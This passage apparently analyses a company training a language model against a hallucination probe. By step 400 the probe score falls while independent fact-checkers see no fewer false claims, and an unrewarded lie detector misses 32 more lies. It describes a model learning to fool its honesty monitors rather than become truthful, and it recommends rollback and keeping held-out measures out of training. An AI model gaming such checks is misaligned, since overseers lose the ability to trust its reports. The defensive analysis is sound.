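At step 200, the probe's hallucination score and the fact-checkers' count of false claims have both fallen, and the lie detector works about as well as before. By step 400, the score has fallen much further but the count hasn't. The lie detector now misses 32 more of the same 200 lies, although it was never part of the reward. The company should stop training and return to the version from step 200.

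The number of examples matters because, with only 25 known lies, the same fall would mean catching 16 instead of 20, which could easily be chance. The fact-checkers should also be independent of any model that labelled the probe's training data, or they may repeat its mistakes.

The company could instead keep the version from step 400 and fit a new lie detector. This might restore the 80% on known lies, but it wouldn't explain why the fact-checkers saw no further improvement, and the new detector could still miss other kinds of lies. Returning to step 200 loses very little, because the last 200 steps didn't reduce false claims.

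If the company later wanted to use the lie detector to reward honesty, it would first need another measure of lying that it kept out of training. The pressure test could serve this purpose for ordinary lies. Nobody has yet shown that any such measure works for strategic deception, so the company should leave the probe for strategic deception out of the reward.
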